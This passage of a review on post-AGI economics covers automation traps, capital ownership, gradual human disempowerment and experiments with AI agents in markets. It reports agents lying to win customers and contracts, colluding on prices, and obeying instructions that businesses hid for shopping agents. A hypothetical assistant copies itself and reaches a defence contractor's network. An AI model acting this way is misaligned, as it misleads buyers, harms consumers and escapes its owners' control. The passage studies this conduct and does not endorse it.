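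|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | 72 − 40 = 32 | 54 − 40 = 14 |
| This firm automates | 24 | 18 |

The firm earns most by matching the others, keeping its team if they keep theirs and automating if they automate. Each firm earns 32 if all keep their teams and 18 if all automate, but once all have automated, a firm that rebuilt its team alone would earn only 14. Expectations can therefore decide the outcome, as they did in Pinter's model of agents that divert computing. If firms expect the local market to shrink, they automate, which shrinks it.

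A temporary remedy can work in Banerjee and Wang's model. They propose that automated firms pay the firms that keep their teams until all the teams are back, after which no firm wants to automate. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the temptation to automate never goes away by itself, so the tax has to last as long as laid-off workers remain poorer.

These models show how people's spending could fall even when nearly every company would prefer that it didn't. But both track money leaving one industry or region and leave out where it goes next. In the world economy as a whole, the wages companies save become someone else's income. If the owners and AI suppliers spend that income on data centres, total demand may hold up while people's share of it falls. Companies could then sell to each other, as in Critch's production web, and would have less reason to care about losing human customers.

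Banerjee and Wang also assume that people working with AI provide a better service than AI alone, so their model fits a transition period better than an economy in which AI does everything. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign of their trap would be profits falling during mass layoffs, and that layoffs haven't yet been large or fast enough to cause such a fall.

### If people own the machines

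Some people who expect AI to do all the work think humans could live on the income from what they own. If people own every processor and robot, all the money these machines make still goes to people.

Income from capital may not go to many people. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures for the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The US figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. Suppose the poorer 90 per cent of people earn 70 per cent of all wages and 10 per cent of all income from capital. If wages make up 60 per cent of total income, these people get 46 per cent of the total. If all income comes from capital, they get 10 per cent, even though nobody has taken any property from them.

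The gap could also widen. Philip Trammell discusses Thomas Piketty's finding that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. From 1980 to 2010, for example, American universities with larger endowments tended to earn higher returns. Countries may differ as much as individuals. Banerjee and Wang find that a region can fall into their trap even if its residents own all the local firms, because the fees still go to an AI supplier elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems keep the income from its machines.

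Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that humanity as a whole could lose its share even if it started with all the capital. He compares people to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics but became a minor or irrelevant force within 100 to 200 years.

Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and most of the growth went to new businesses that the old landowning families didn't own. Millidge expects today's investors to have the same difficulty sharing in the growth from AI. Index funds mostly hold large existing companies, and a new company that grows quickly may need little outside money. Owners also can't capture all the value of what they provide. A landlord who doesn't know how profitable a factory will be can't set a rent that takes all its profit,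 so the factory's owner keeps some and invests it. AI agents could build up savings in the same way.

Even if the original owners keep 99 per cent of their share of the economy in each round of investment, they will have lost half of it after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that established owners keep less than half in each round. At 50 per cent, their share would fall to about 6 per cent of its original size after four rounds. Fast growth would shorten each round. He thinks people would probably still become much richer during this time.

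However, the aristocrats lost their share to other people. Humanity loses its share in this way only if AI agents can keep wealth for themselves, or if whoever runs the companies can ignore the owners. The law doesn't currently let an AI agent own anything, so its savings belong to somebody else. Wealth might also flow both ways. If AI agents also lost 1 per cent of their share to people in each round, each side would end up with half. But people would need to sell something the agents wanted.

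Readers on the forum LessWrong raised other objections to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average, and others answered that this overlooks the many noble families that lost everything. Another reader thought loyal AI would solve most of the problem, arguing that aristocrats with a tenth of the capital might well have kept it if a tenth of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer.

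All of this assumes that property rights will last. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why we should presume that people will keep owning the capital when AI systems and robots can multiply without limit. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit complains more generally that economists change a few numbers and assume that the structure of society stays much the same. Shares are worth something only while courts and police enforce the owner's rights, and AI may be doing much of that work too.

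### Obedient AI and its owners

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that if AI systems do what their owners want, it is hard to see how the owners could lose control of them. It accepts that states would have less reason to look after people whose work they no longer need, and that power could pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials. But it finds little argument that this group would lose power too. A reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly thinks that a concentration of power among humans, or plainly disobedient AI, is more likely than everybody losing power.

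This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but people who own no AI could lose their income and influence even if every AI system worked perfectly.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each system follow its designer's intentions isn't enough, because the economy can drift away from what people want even while every system carries out its instructions. Millidge adds that shareholders already have much less control than managers, who know the business better and care more about it than someone with shares in hundreds of companies. AI managers would be faster and harder to follow. An owner who insisted on understanding every decision could fall behind, like Critch's directors who gave up their meetings. As in Critch's dispute with Christiano, much depends on whether agents can stay loyal without such checks.

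One reader in the LessWrong discussion argued that a peaceful loss of human control wouldn't necessarily be bad, because if advanced AI agents deserve moral consideration, people could share the future with them as parents do with children. Another asked whether the agents would show people the same consideration.

### Could governments give people the money?

A government could tax the owners of AI and share out the proceeds. In the land example, where buyers other than ordinary people have 900, a 5 per cent tax on those buyers would raise 45 and increase people's spending by almost half. To restore people's 70 per cent share, the government would have to take 600, or two thirds of the others' money. In a very rich economy, a fairly small tax would therefore be enough to prevent poverty, but preserving people's influence over what the economy produces would take a much larger one.

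The government also has to want to do it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states look after their citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order to shoot. If most tax revenue comes from AI and AI does most of the policing, governments will have less reason to listen to their citizens. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that AI would make those already in power more effective and harder to displace.

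Redistribution could even increase people's dependence on the state. People who came to live on state payments would lose some of the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the state could use the payments as leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state, just as the state's own reasons to serve people are weakening.

Companies would also have money to spend on preventing reform. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to influence laws and public attitudes. If people get most of their news and advice from AI systems, they may find it harder to agree that something is wrong or to organise against it.

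Oil states give some idea of what could happen. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudis and Omanis live fairly comfortably but have little say in how their countries are run, which is closer to relative disempowerment than to absolute.

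Norway is a more hopeful case, since it has a lot of oil and is still a democracy with generous public services. An essay quoted in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the best outcome of an AI economy as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive sudden wealth. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so their government has never had to operate without their labor and tax revenue.

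Millidge expects people's political power to last longer than their economic power, and thinks welfare states will probably pass on a good deal of the new wealth. Sahoo (2026) is more pessimistic in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. In Sahoo's simulation, people lose the ability to take back control after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for challenging AI decisions. These figures are weak evidence about timing because they come from the simulation's assumptions, not from observing real governments.

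People have the most bargaining power while governments still need their work, so *Position* urges governments to pass a tax on AI before they lose the incentive.

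## What have experiments with AI agents in markets found?

The warnings about wages, ownership and political power concern an economy that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test them directly. But researchers can put AI agents into small markets and observe how competition affects qualities that nobody pays for. Most of these markets are simulations with pretend money and a few hundred agents at most, but in one, real people traded belongings such as a snowboard and a folding bike.

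### Accuracy that nobody pays for

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets in which 20 agents sold answers to arithmetic problems, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent replaced it. The new agent's prompt was an altered copy of a prompt used by one of the five most profitable agents. Claude also wrote the altered copies. It was told to vary the prompt but given no hint of what would count as an improvement.

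In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer and paid nothing to write, so they had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Accuracy rose from 37 per cent in the first round to 94 per cent in the last.

In the other market, agents paid nothing for wrong answers but one unit for each token (a piece of text, often a short word) they wrote. An agent that wrote 310 tokens per answer, about the average at the start, lost 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. By the last round, agents wrote 160 tokens on average, and accuracy had fallen from 37 per cent to 10 per cent.

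The model gets such sums right mostly by writing out the steps. In this market, writing them out cost money and a correct answer earned nothing extra, so the prompts came to discourage it, and accuracy fell. Late prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the first market told agents to double-check their work.

Claude's rewriting might have changed the agents even without the market, for example if Claude tends to make instructions longer. To check this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral version without money. In each round they replaced two randomly chosen agents with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, although ten runs were too few to rule out chance. The collapse to 10 per cent was therefore in the opposite direction to any drift that the rewriting caused. Drift may explain part of the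 rise to 94 per cent, but accuracy in that market still ended clearly higher than in the neutral version.

No agent could have decided to cut corners, because none knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds. Each may have been trying to help with every question. Bankruptcy removed the agents whose prompts led them to show their working. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all 20 final agents descended from a single starting agent.

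The first market charged for errors, and errors nearly disappeared, as supporters of markets would expect. The second had no customers who could leave. Nobody would keep buying from a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the second result applies mainly to work that buyers can't check, like the forecast the baker's agent bought. Pilgrim and colleagues also used only one model and did not test a market that charges for both tokens and errors, which would be closer to most real businesses. Their agents never traded with each other.

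### Lying to win customers

A pitch can win a sale because it is clearer or because it contains a lie. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked at which of these models learn when they compete for an audience. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each product on a list from Amazon, a model wrote competing sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. They did the same with campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments, with these results:

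| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

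The increases look larger in the paper's abstract, which gives them in relative terms. For instance, disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts, which the abstract reports as a rise of 188.6 per cent. The abstract also pairs results from two different models, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes for Llama and a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation for Qwen.

The persuasion also worked on real people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent). The effect on honesty is less certain. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated audiences that had an age, an income and an education but no life story, misleading sales pitches still became more common on average, but false claims in election messages did not.

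Any kind of training might also have caused some of the change, since there was no equivalent of Pilgrim's neutral version. And the simulated customers never received the product. A real buyer whose silicone case turned out to be hard plastic could return it and write a bad review, which would make the lie less profitable.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own instructions. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's contract. Each knew its real skills, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client, which saw only what the bidders said. It also played an auditor, which knew the truth and counted false claims. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened, revised its instructions once and bid again.

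After the revision, all six models won more contracts and made false claims in more of their turns, even when their original instructions didn't mention deception. GPT-5 won 6 per cent of contracts before the revision and 48 per cent after it, while the share of its turns with a false claim rose from 64 to 78 per cent. Its skills hadn't changed, so it won the extra contracts because of what it told the client.

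However, between 84 and 94 per cent of sessions already contained a false claim before any revision. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models exaggerate when they bid for work than that competition makes honest models dishonest.

The experiment by Ying and colleagues never really tested an honest bidder. They told some agents to make their instructions more honest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract, but it still made false claims in about 40 per cent of its turns. It made more than five false claims per session, while agents that revised their instructions without guidance made fewer than four.

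Ying and colleagues took instructions that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. The agents they had encouraged to deceive did best, and two models won every time. With its supposedly honest instructions, Qwen3-Max won 67 per cent of the time, still far more than the 11 to 22 per cent for agents with unrevised instructions. Deception was easy to reuse because a boast about long experience can support a bid for almost any job, whereas an honest bid has to rest on skills that suit the particular client.

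The agents often knew they were being deceptive. When asked to judge their own statements, the agents that had revised without guidance admitted every deception the auditor found. Among the agents encouraged to deceive, Gemini and Qwen missed about 30 per cent of theirs. Asking an agent whether it has been honest could therefore help a client, but it would be least informative with agents that had practised lying.

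The client in this experiment had none of the protections that Miller and Drexler counted on, such as sellers' records and cash bonds. A bidder that won by lying also never had to do the job. The results support the view that honest trade needs such protections, but don't show whether they would be enough.

### Did the agents get their owners a good deal?

Some of the best results for users come from *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built. Each customer has a shopping agent, and each business has a selling agent. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The shopping agents have to ask businesses about details such as parking and outdoor seating.

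Bansal and colleagues valued a successful purchase at twice the usual price of what the customer wanted. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas that usually costs $11, at a restaurant with outdoor tables. The meal is worth $22 to her, so she gains $12 if her agent gets it for $10. If the restaurant has no outdoor tables, the meal is worth nothing to her and she loses $10.

When agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got their customers nearly the largest possible gain, more than a shopper who picked at random among businesses that met every requirement. With an ordinary search tool, the commercial models did worse, but they still beat a shopper who knew every price and bought the cheapest matching meal without checking for outdoor tables. An agent can ask ten restaurants about seating at almost no cost, while few people would phone that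 many.

Customers gained less when the search tool returned 100 results instead of three. Their gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

Agents also accepted offers too quickly. Every model accepted the first offer it received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and third offers rarely succeeded. A restaurant could therefore gain more by replying a second sooner than by cooking better food or lowering its prices, even though nobody chose to reward speed.

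Some businesses in the simulation cheated by claiming false awards, inventing reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants or hiding instructions to the shopping agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this manipulation. GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent every payment to the business that hid instructions.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes by the shopping agents, because every agent had instructions to get the most for its customer. Better models may make fewer mistakes. But the market was static. Agents and customers couldn't learn from a bad meal, and businesses couldn't adapt to the agents' habits, for example by competing to reply first.

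A more capable agent can also take money from people with weaker agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this by having AI agents trade the belongings of 69 company employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got $100 to spend. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting them.

The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They worked from interviews of less than ten minutes, and one bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Another, which was allowed to buy itself a present, bought 19 ping-pong balls. People mostly considered the deals fair, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

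Anthropic secretly ran the market four times, and only one run led to real exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of the runs. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

People whose agent was Haiku got worse terms than people whose agent was Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference, so people couldn't make up for a weaker agent that way.

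The owners hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed versions and Haiku in the other, and they compared the results without being told which model had produced them. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

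The experiment had too few people to prove that owners can't tell a good agent from a bad one, and they may not have cared much about $2.50 on a second-hand item. But real customers would find it even harder to tell, since they wouldn't see what another agent could have got them. As with the sponsored flights, they would then have no reason to switch.

The price differences in Project Deal only moved money from one colleague to another, so they would cancel out if everyone had Opus. The extra deals could produce a net gain, because a trade can leave both sides better off. The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered and were trading with colleagues they would see again. A company selling to strangers might use a better agent with less concern for its customers.

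### Prices that stay too high

Suppose two shops sell the same bottle of juice, which costs each of them $1. Every day 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. At $2, each shop makes a profit of $50 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $1.90 gets all the customers and makes $90, until its rival does the same. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls almost to $1 and customers get nearly all the benefit. A shop that expects this may leave its price at $2, and if both shops think that way, customers overpay even though the shops never agreed to keep prices high.

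Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two AI agents set prices for rival firms over many rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and showed it past prices and its own sales. The instructions didn't suggest cooperation, and the agents couldn't send each other messages. Prices still quickly settled above the competitive level.

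Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, profits came close to what a monopolist would have made. When they instead mentioned that a lower price could bring more sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

Agents that wrote more about avoiding price wars also charged more. To test whether this reasoning caused the higher prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price. The paper's main result also held with GPT-5.2 in an August 2026 revision, so it isn't limited to early models.

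But AI sellers don't always keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in a market where every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Agents that read the full record of prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every round kept prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of past results, and every 25 rounds they chose a set of prices and how often to charge each one. When two of these agents competed, prices fell towards the competitive level.

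A likely reason is that an agent with the full record can see its rival holding a high price and match it, while an agent with only a summary sees that a high price earned little and tries a lower one. Similar agents also earned money by undercutting older pricing programs that learned more slowly.

Mixed markets were less predictable. In some, one agent kept its price high while the other learned to charge a little less and take the sales. Both prices could then stay well above cost.

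High prices may come from what the agents can see and how often they act, so a regulator who read only the agents' instructions could miss the cause. Sellers also choose these settings, and they have a reason to choose the ones that earn more. But running the model to set a new price every round is expensive, so sellers of cheap goods may prefer to set prices less often, which happens to suit buyers.

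### Price wars and fake sellers

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) found the opposite problem, that prices fell so low that the sellers went out of business. Five AI-run firms sold one product to 50 consumers for 365 simulated days. Each firm paid $1 per unit and $2 a day to stay open. Consumers compared a few firms and bought from the cheapest.

When consumers compared three firms, the result depended heavily on which model ran the firms:

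| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.4 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.9 |

The Gemini firms undercut each other until they sold at a loss. Consumers paid low prices for a while, but after most firms had failed, the survivor could charge more than three times its costs. The Claude firms all stayed in business and charged much less in the end.

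Karten and colleagues then told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. This worked well when each consumer saw only one firm. When consumers compared all five, more than 65 per cent of firms failed, even if every firm had the instruction. Comparing more firms made the price war worse, though it usually helps buyers.

Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep the market stable. Rival firms without the special instruction never survived alongside the model before this training, but survived 68 per cent of the time after it. Keeping rivals in business protects buyers from a later monopoly, but a firm that refuses to follow its rivals' price cuts also gives those rivals less reason to make them. In the markets the researchers considered stable, buyers still paid between about 1.5 and 2.7 times the unit cost.

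The collapse may depend on details of the simulation. It taxed each firm's cash at 5 per cent a day, so firms could hardly save for a bad month. It also had only three runs for each setting, so Gemini's 87 per cent is 13 firms out of 15. Fish and colleagues had two sellers rather than five, and two sellers can keep a price high more easily. Together, these experiments don't show that AI agents tend to charge either too much or too little.

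Karten and colleagues also built a market for used cars with 12 buyers and 12 sellers. One dishonest agent controlled up to nine of the sellers and described poor cars as much better ones. When a seller's rating fell too low, the agent dropped that name and started again under a new one with a rating of 0.8 out of 1, a trick Miller and Drexler had worried about.

Most of the buyers' money went to honest sellers, even when most sellers were fake. When three of the 12 sellers were fake, they received less than 5 per cent of the money. When nine were fake, they received 10 to 17 per cent. But buyers protected themselves partly by refusing to buy, and purchases fell from about ten a round to six. Fraud therefore also hurt honest sellers and the buyers who ended up without a car.

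When there were six fakes, telling buyers to check whether the price, description and rating made sense together reduced the fakes' share by about 30 per cent. Giving each new name a low starting rating, or requiring it to post the cash bond that Miller and Drexler suggested, would probably have made the fraud less profitable.

### From small markets to an economy

Experiments like these are good for finding causes because a researcher can change one rule and run the same market again, which nobody can do with a real economy. Bichler and colleagues could see how changing an agent's information affected prices, and Pilgrim and colleagues could separate the effect of bankruptcy from that of rewriting.

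These experiments are a much worse guide to how common a problem will be. Customers in El and Zou's experiment couldn't return a product, and the client in Ying's couldn't ask for references, so both experiments probably make lying look more profitable than it would be in a well-run market. Other omissions make the results look too good. The shopping agents in Magentic Marketplace had no advertisers to please, and nobody in Project Deal stood to make a lot of money by exploiting a colleague's agent.

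Another reason for caution is that results vary by model. In the same simulated market, one model bankrupted most of its firms and another bankrupted none. Companies have already replaced many of the models in these experiments, so a failure rate from 2025 is weak evidence of how an agent on sale today would perform. A pattern that appears in many models, such as accepting the first offer, deserves more attention, though newer models may not show it.

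None of these experiments tests what happens as people's share of spending falls. The simulated customers don't lose their jobs to the agents that serve them, and the agents can't use their profits to become customers. Chassang's farming game comes closer, since the people in it have nothing to sell, but they have no income to lose either. A better test would run much longer, let customers discover bad work only after paying for it, and make their income depend on jobs that the agents could take.

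## What could make these markets answer to people who are not paying?

In the earlier example, a task was worth $10 to the buyer, and it cost the seller $6 and outsiders $7. The trade went ahead because the buyer and seller gained $4 between them and didn't pay for the harm. The most direct remedy is to make them pay. If a government charges the seller $7 for the harm, the seller's cost rises to $13, which is more than the task is worth to the buyer, so they won't trade. This works even if neither agent cares about the outsiders or knows they exist.

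Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. Unlike a ban, it lets the trade go ahead if the harm is only $3, because the seller's cost then rises only to $9. The charge also gives the seller a reason to do less harm. Suppose a cleaner method costs $1 more and cuts the harm from $7 to $2. The seller's total cost falls from $13 to $9, so the buyer gets the task done with less harm to outsiders.

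Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automated tasks that works in the same way, charging each company for the sales its rivals lose when it automates. They suggest spending the revenue on retraining. As laid-off workers find better-paid jobs, each layoff costs other companies less, and the tax can fall. Giving workers a share of profits does much less, and no company would volunteer for it, because most of the workers' extra spending would go to its rivals.

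A charge can protect people who have no money, including people not yet born, because the government acts for them. But someone has to measure the harm. If officials put the $7 harm at $3, a trade that gains the parties $4 still goes ahead, and society loses $3. Lost trust between neighbours can't be metered the way noise from a data centre can. An agent looking for the cheapest method will tend to find one whose harms the charge leaves out.

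### Liability and insurance

Courts can set the charge after the harm has happened. Suppose one task in 1,000 causes an accident that costs outsiders $7,000. If the seller has to compensate them every time, it can expect to pay $7 per task, and the trade stops as it did under the tax. No official has to estimate the risk in advance. But if victims can identify the seller in only half the cases, the expected payment falls to $3.50, the task costs $9.50 to provide, and the trade goes ahead. Victims also won't go to court over a cent, so liability works best for large and visible harms.

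A seller with little money has less to lose from an accident. If it owns only $1,000, it can lose at most $1 per task on average. The law can deal with this by requiring insurance. An insurer that has to pay the full $7,000 will charge at least $7 per task, so even a seller with no assets pays for the harm. The insurer also has a reason to inspect the agent. If a safety check cuts accidents to one task in 4,000, the premium can fall to about $1.75.

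Insurers work out premiums from past claims, and there are few of these for new kinds of agent. Insurers also rely on accidents happening at different times. If thousands of policyholders use the same AI model and it makes the same mistake on the same day, the insurer may go bankrupt. Insurance is therefore weakest against the kind of shared disaster in Pinter's model, where a government may have to limit what agents do before anything goes wrong.

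Liability can also fall on someone who can't do much about the risk. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of who should control an agent's access to online platforms, assumes that the security risk to others falls as the agent's developer spends more on safety, but that each extra unit of spending reduces it by less. Suppose the expected harm is 12 with no spending, 6 after one unit, 4 after two and 3 after three, and each unit costs 1.5. A developer who has to pay for all the harm buys two units. A developer who pays for only a fifth of the harm buys none, because even the first unit would cost 1.5 and save it only 1.2.

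Sometimes nobody can tell whose agent caused harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

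Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which AI agents would run but identifiable people would have to own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, and the law would treat a contract or payment without one as if it had never happened. People harmed by an agent could trace its actions to an owner, and could claim compensation from the A-corp's own money even when the owner wasn't at fault. The agents running the A-corp would need that money for their own goals, so they would have a reason to avoid lawsuits.

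Companies probably wouldn't all adopt A-corps voluntarily, so Arbel and colleagues think the law would have to require them. An A-corp could also have too little money to pay for the harm it does, so insurance would still be needed. A more serious worry is that A-corps would survive by holding on to money and computing power, as the companies in Critch's production web do. Human ownership offers some protection against this, but only while the owners can control their A-corps.

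Interactions among many agents may also cause harm, with no single agent at fault. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable body, much as the law treats a corporation. They propose that AI overseers watch the market and freeze suspicious payments, while human experts decide the hardest cases. This depends on records that nobody can alter. Such records would help establish what happened, but a court would still have to decide who should pay.

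### Bargaining by AI agents

The people harmed could also offer the traders $5 to call off the trade, which would leave both sides better off. Coase argued in 1960 that people could reach an efficient outcome this way, without a tax, if bargaining cost nothing and the law made everyone's rights clear.

Bargaining usually costs too much when many people each lose a little. If the $7 of harm falls on 7,000 people, each loses a tenth of a cent. If it costs each of them one cent to learn about the trade and reply, they would spend $70 to prevent $7 of harm. But if each person has an AI agent that can do this for a hundredth of a cent, they would spend 70 cents in total. That leaves $6.30, which is more than enough to outbid the traders.

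*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) argues that AI agents could bargain on behalf of people affected by what others do. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma asks diesel lorries to pay a "clean air fee" for using their street, and a lorry's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route. If a neighbour has to get to hospital, the other agents drop the fee. In another example, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a price for accepting a factory's pollution.

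In both examples the residents start with a right to clean air, or at least to payment for losing it. Without that right, they would have to pay the lorry to stay away. If bargaining is free, the trade that gains $4 and does $7 of harm turns out as follows:

| | Outsiders have $10 between them | Outsiders have $3 between them |
|---|---|---|
| Traders have the right to go ahead | Outsiders pay them to stop | The trade goes ahead |
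| Outsiders have the right to refuse | The trade stops | The trade stops |

Easier bargaining therefore doesn't help poor people much unless they also have the legal right to refuse harmful trades. With that right, they don't need any money, because the traders would have to offer them $7 to make a trade worth only $4. If the traders instead have the right to go ahead, an agent could propose harmful trades just to collect payments for dropping them, and AI would make it easy to produce thousands of such proposals.

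Krier accepts much of this. He calls who starts with which rights a constitutional choice and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics. He notes that a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash. Krier would give everyone a basic agent or some free computing so that the rich don't have the only good agents, and he would settle some community questions by equal votes instead of money. A free agent would help people bargain, but it would not give them money or rights to trade.

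Writers and artists are in a better position than most. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes agents that find people who want to use a creator's work, negotiate terms and enforce them. This can work because copyright already lets creators refuse permission. The pedestrians whose phones supplied the baker's data may have no comparable right, depending on where they live.

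When everyone has the right to refuse, one person can hold out for an enormous payment. Krier suggests that a group of homeowners facing a developer should each privately state the least they would accept. Software would then offer the developer a single deal that pays every household the same price. He argues that homeowners would do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating risks losing the deal, but a household can sometimes gain by exaggerating. Suppose nine households would accept $10,000 and a tenth would accept $15,000. The lowest price that all ten would accept is $15,000. If the tenth household claims to need $20,000 and the developer can afford it, all ten get $20,000. Krier's second safeguard is stronger. People would pay a tax on the price they name, so exaggerating would cost them money.

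Even free bargaining may fail when a company does better by breaking the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider laid-off workers whose agents negotiate severance pay. With the earlier numbers, companies automate 30 percentage points more of their tasks than would be best for them as a group. Severance of 0.20 per task would narrow this gap to about 21 points. Only a payment of 0.70 would close it, and automating would then save the companies nothing. A voluntary agreement among the companies wouldn't hold, but a binding contract that took effect only if every company signed might, at least until a new company entered the industry.

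### How well do agents bargain now?

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, economists expect agents to make trading dramatically cheaper. Imas and Krishnan tested whether easy conversation was enough for agents to trade successfully. Each AI agent in their experiment started with one good and wanted another. Two agents could easily swap, but in groups of 8 to 12, fewer than half got what they wanted. A central planner helped slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs also made little difference, and the IOUs never came to be used as money. When Imas and Krishnan gave the agents an exchange with money, every agent got the good it wanted.

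Swapping goods is a different problem from preventing harm, and the exchange had none of the delays or shortages of a real one. But the result suggests that today's agents can't use their ability to negotiate until someone builds them a marketplace. Researchers have also begun to test whether agents can make lasting promises. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which self-interested agents write their own contracts, some in formal code and some in ordinary language.

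Readers raised other objections to Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute blog. One worried that people with better agents would cheat the payment system or bribe whoever enforced it. Another pointed out that a company may not want to spend computing time haggling with every customer, even if it loses some of them. That reader thought large intermediary institutions would have to bargain for many people at once.

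### Auctions that charge for the loss to others

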